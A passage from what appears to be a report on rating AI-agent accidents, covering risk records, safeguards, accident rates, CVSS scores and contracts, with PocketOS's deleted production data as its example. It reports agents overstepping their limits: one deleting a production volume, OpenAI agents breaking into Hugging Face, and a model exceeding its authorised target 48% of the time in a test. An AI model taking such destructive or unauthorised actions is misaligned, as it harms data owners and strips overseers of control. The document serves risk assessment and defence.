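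The boundary affects which row shows the loss. An analyst who treated the agent alone as the vulnerable system could move the same two High ratings to the row for other systems.

The trigger field has three options for describing how ordinary the circumstances were. "Ordinary" means that staff give the agent such tasks, and meet such conditions, in their normal work. "Unusual" covers rare but realistic situations. "Contrived" covers accidents that happen only when a tester has arranged the circumstances to provoke them. OpenAI's overwriting test would be contrived because its designers planted the changes. A high accident rate under contrived conditions may matter less than a low one under ordinary conditions.

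Failed and missing safeguards have separate rows because a company has to find out why an existing safeguard didn't stop the accident, but only has to build a missing one. OWASP blames this kind of deletion on a lack of "'blast radius' guardrails or confirmation protocols", and most of the PocketOS failures were missing protections. These rows also show progress sooner than the accident rate can. When Railway introduced its 48-hour delay, an analyst could have removed the undo period from the missing safeguards and changed Recovery to User that day, without running any tests.

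The accident rate should be recorded as "unknown" because nobody has published how many similar runs ended without damage. PocketOS could make a rough estimate by counting its agent's past runs in its logs. If it found 10,000 runs and one accident, the Wilson interval would be from about one in 57,000 to one in 1,800. This estimate would probably still be too high, because PocketOS would be counting only because it had an accident, while companies with equally busy agents and no accident wouldn't have counted their runs.

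A company should never treat an unknown accident rate as zero. It could first sort its records by the size of the loss and whether the owner can undo it, then use the rate to order accidents that tie. A permanent loss of production data would then stay near the top of the list while its rate was unknown.

### When to add an attack score

The record should include a CVSS score only if an attacker could cause the same action. At PocketOS, someone who stole the token could have sent the same deletion command over the internet. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, so an analyst could treat it as a low-privilege credential. If the attack is also easy to carry out and needs no help from a user, Scope is unchanged, and only integrity and availability are lost (both High), the score is 8.1. A full assessment of the token would probably also count the loss of confidentiality, since a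 thief could have read the company's data. Rating that loss High would raise the score to 8.8.

A prompt injection attack might also get its own score, once the security team has shown that hostile text can reach the agent. If an agent misreads a folder name in a way no outsider can influence, the field for the attack score should be marked "none", because a blank could suggest that nobody had checked.

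Keeping the attack score separate prevents a fix for one problem from hiding the other. If PocketOS moved the token to a secure store that only the agent could open, the token would be much harder to steal, and the company could lower the urgency it assigns to the attack. The agent could still delete the volume, so the rest of the record would stay the same.

### Practical objections

Many issue trackers have one severity field, and many contracts set repair deadlines by CVSS score, so a record with a dozen rows fits neither. A company that needs one label can keep the full record and use NIST's method to combine likelihood and impact into a single level from Very low to Very high. NIST also recommends documenting the likelihood and impact of events in a risk register, a list of risks that managers use to set priorities across an organisation. Accidents would fit easily in that register.

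Contracts are harder to change. A supplier who has promised to fix within 30 days every flaw that scores 7.0 or more has promised nothing about an accident without a score. The customer could invent a CVSS vector to trigger the deadline, but the supplier could respond with an equally defensible vector that scores 6.0. A clause that sets a deadline for any accident that destroys production data and that the customer can't undo would work better, because both parties can check whether that has happened.

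Two scales could also split attention. A security team that already has more vulnerabilities than it can fix might leave the accident list to somebody else, and a defect such as the PocketOS token would appear on both lists. This risk is serious enough that the lists should at least share an owner and a set of deadlines. A company could decide, for example, that an irrecoverable accident in ordinary use has the same deadline as a Critical vulnerability. Staff would then compare due dates instead of scores. A single list can also misdirect attention, because CVSS can rank a minor accident above the loss of a whole database when analysts choose different attackers.

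Accident rates also go out of date quickly. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so 0% of the time. A company that switched to Astra but still used Sol's rate would greatly overestimate this risk. The overwriting test suggests that newer models aren't always safer.

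Even the name of a model may not be specific enough. In *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), OpenAI explains that ChatGPT had moved to a new version of Sol while Codex, the company's coding tool, still used the July version. Two teams could therefore have correctly measured different accident rates for "GPT-5.6 Sol" in the same week.

A company can record a date and an exact version with each accident rate, and change the rate to "unknown" when the model, its tools or its permissions change. It can then rerun the same automated tasks on the new version. Each rerun costs money, and a small company may only be able to afford a few hundred runs. That is enough to catch an agent that has become much worse, but not to confirm that a rare accident has become rarer. The rows on impact, recovery and safeguards would need only a quick review, since a new model doesn't change what an access token can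 delete.
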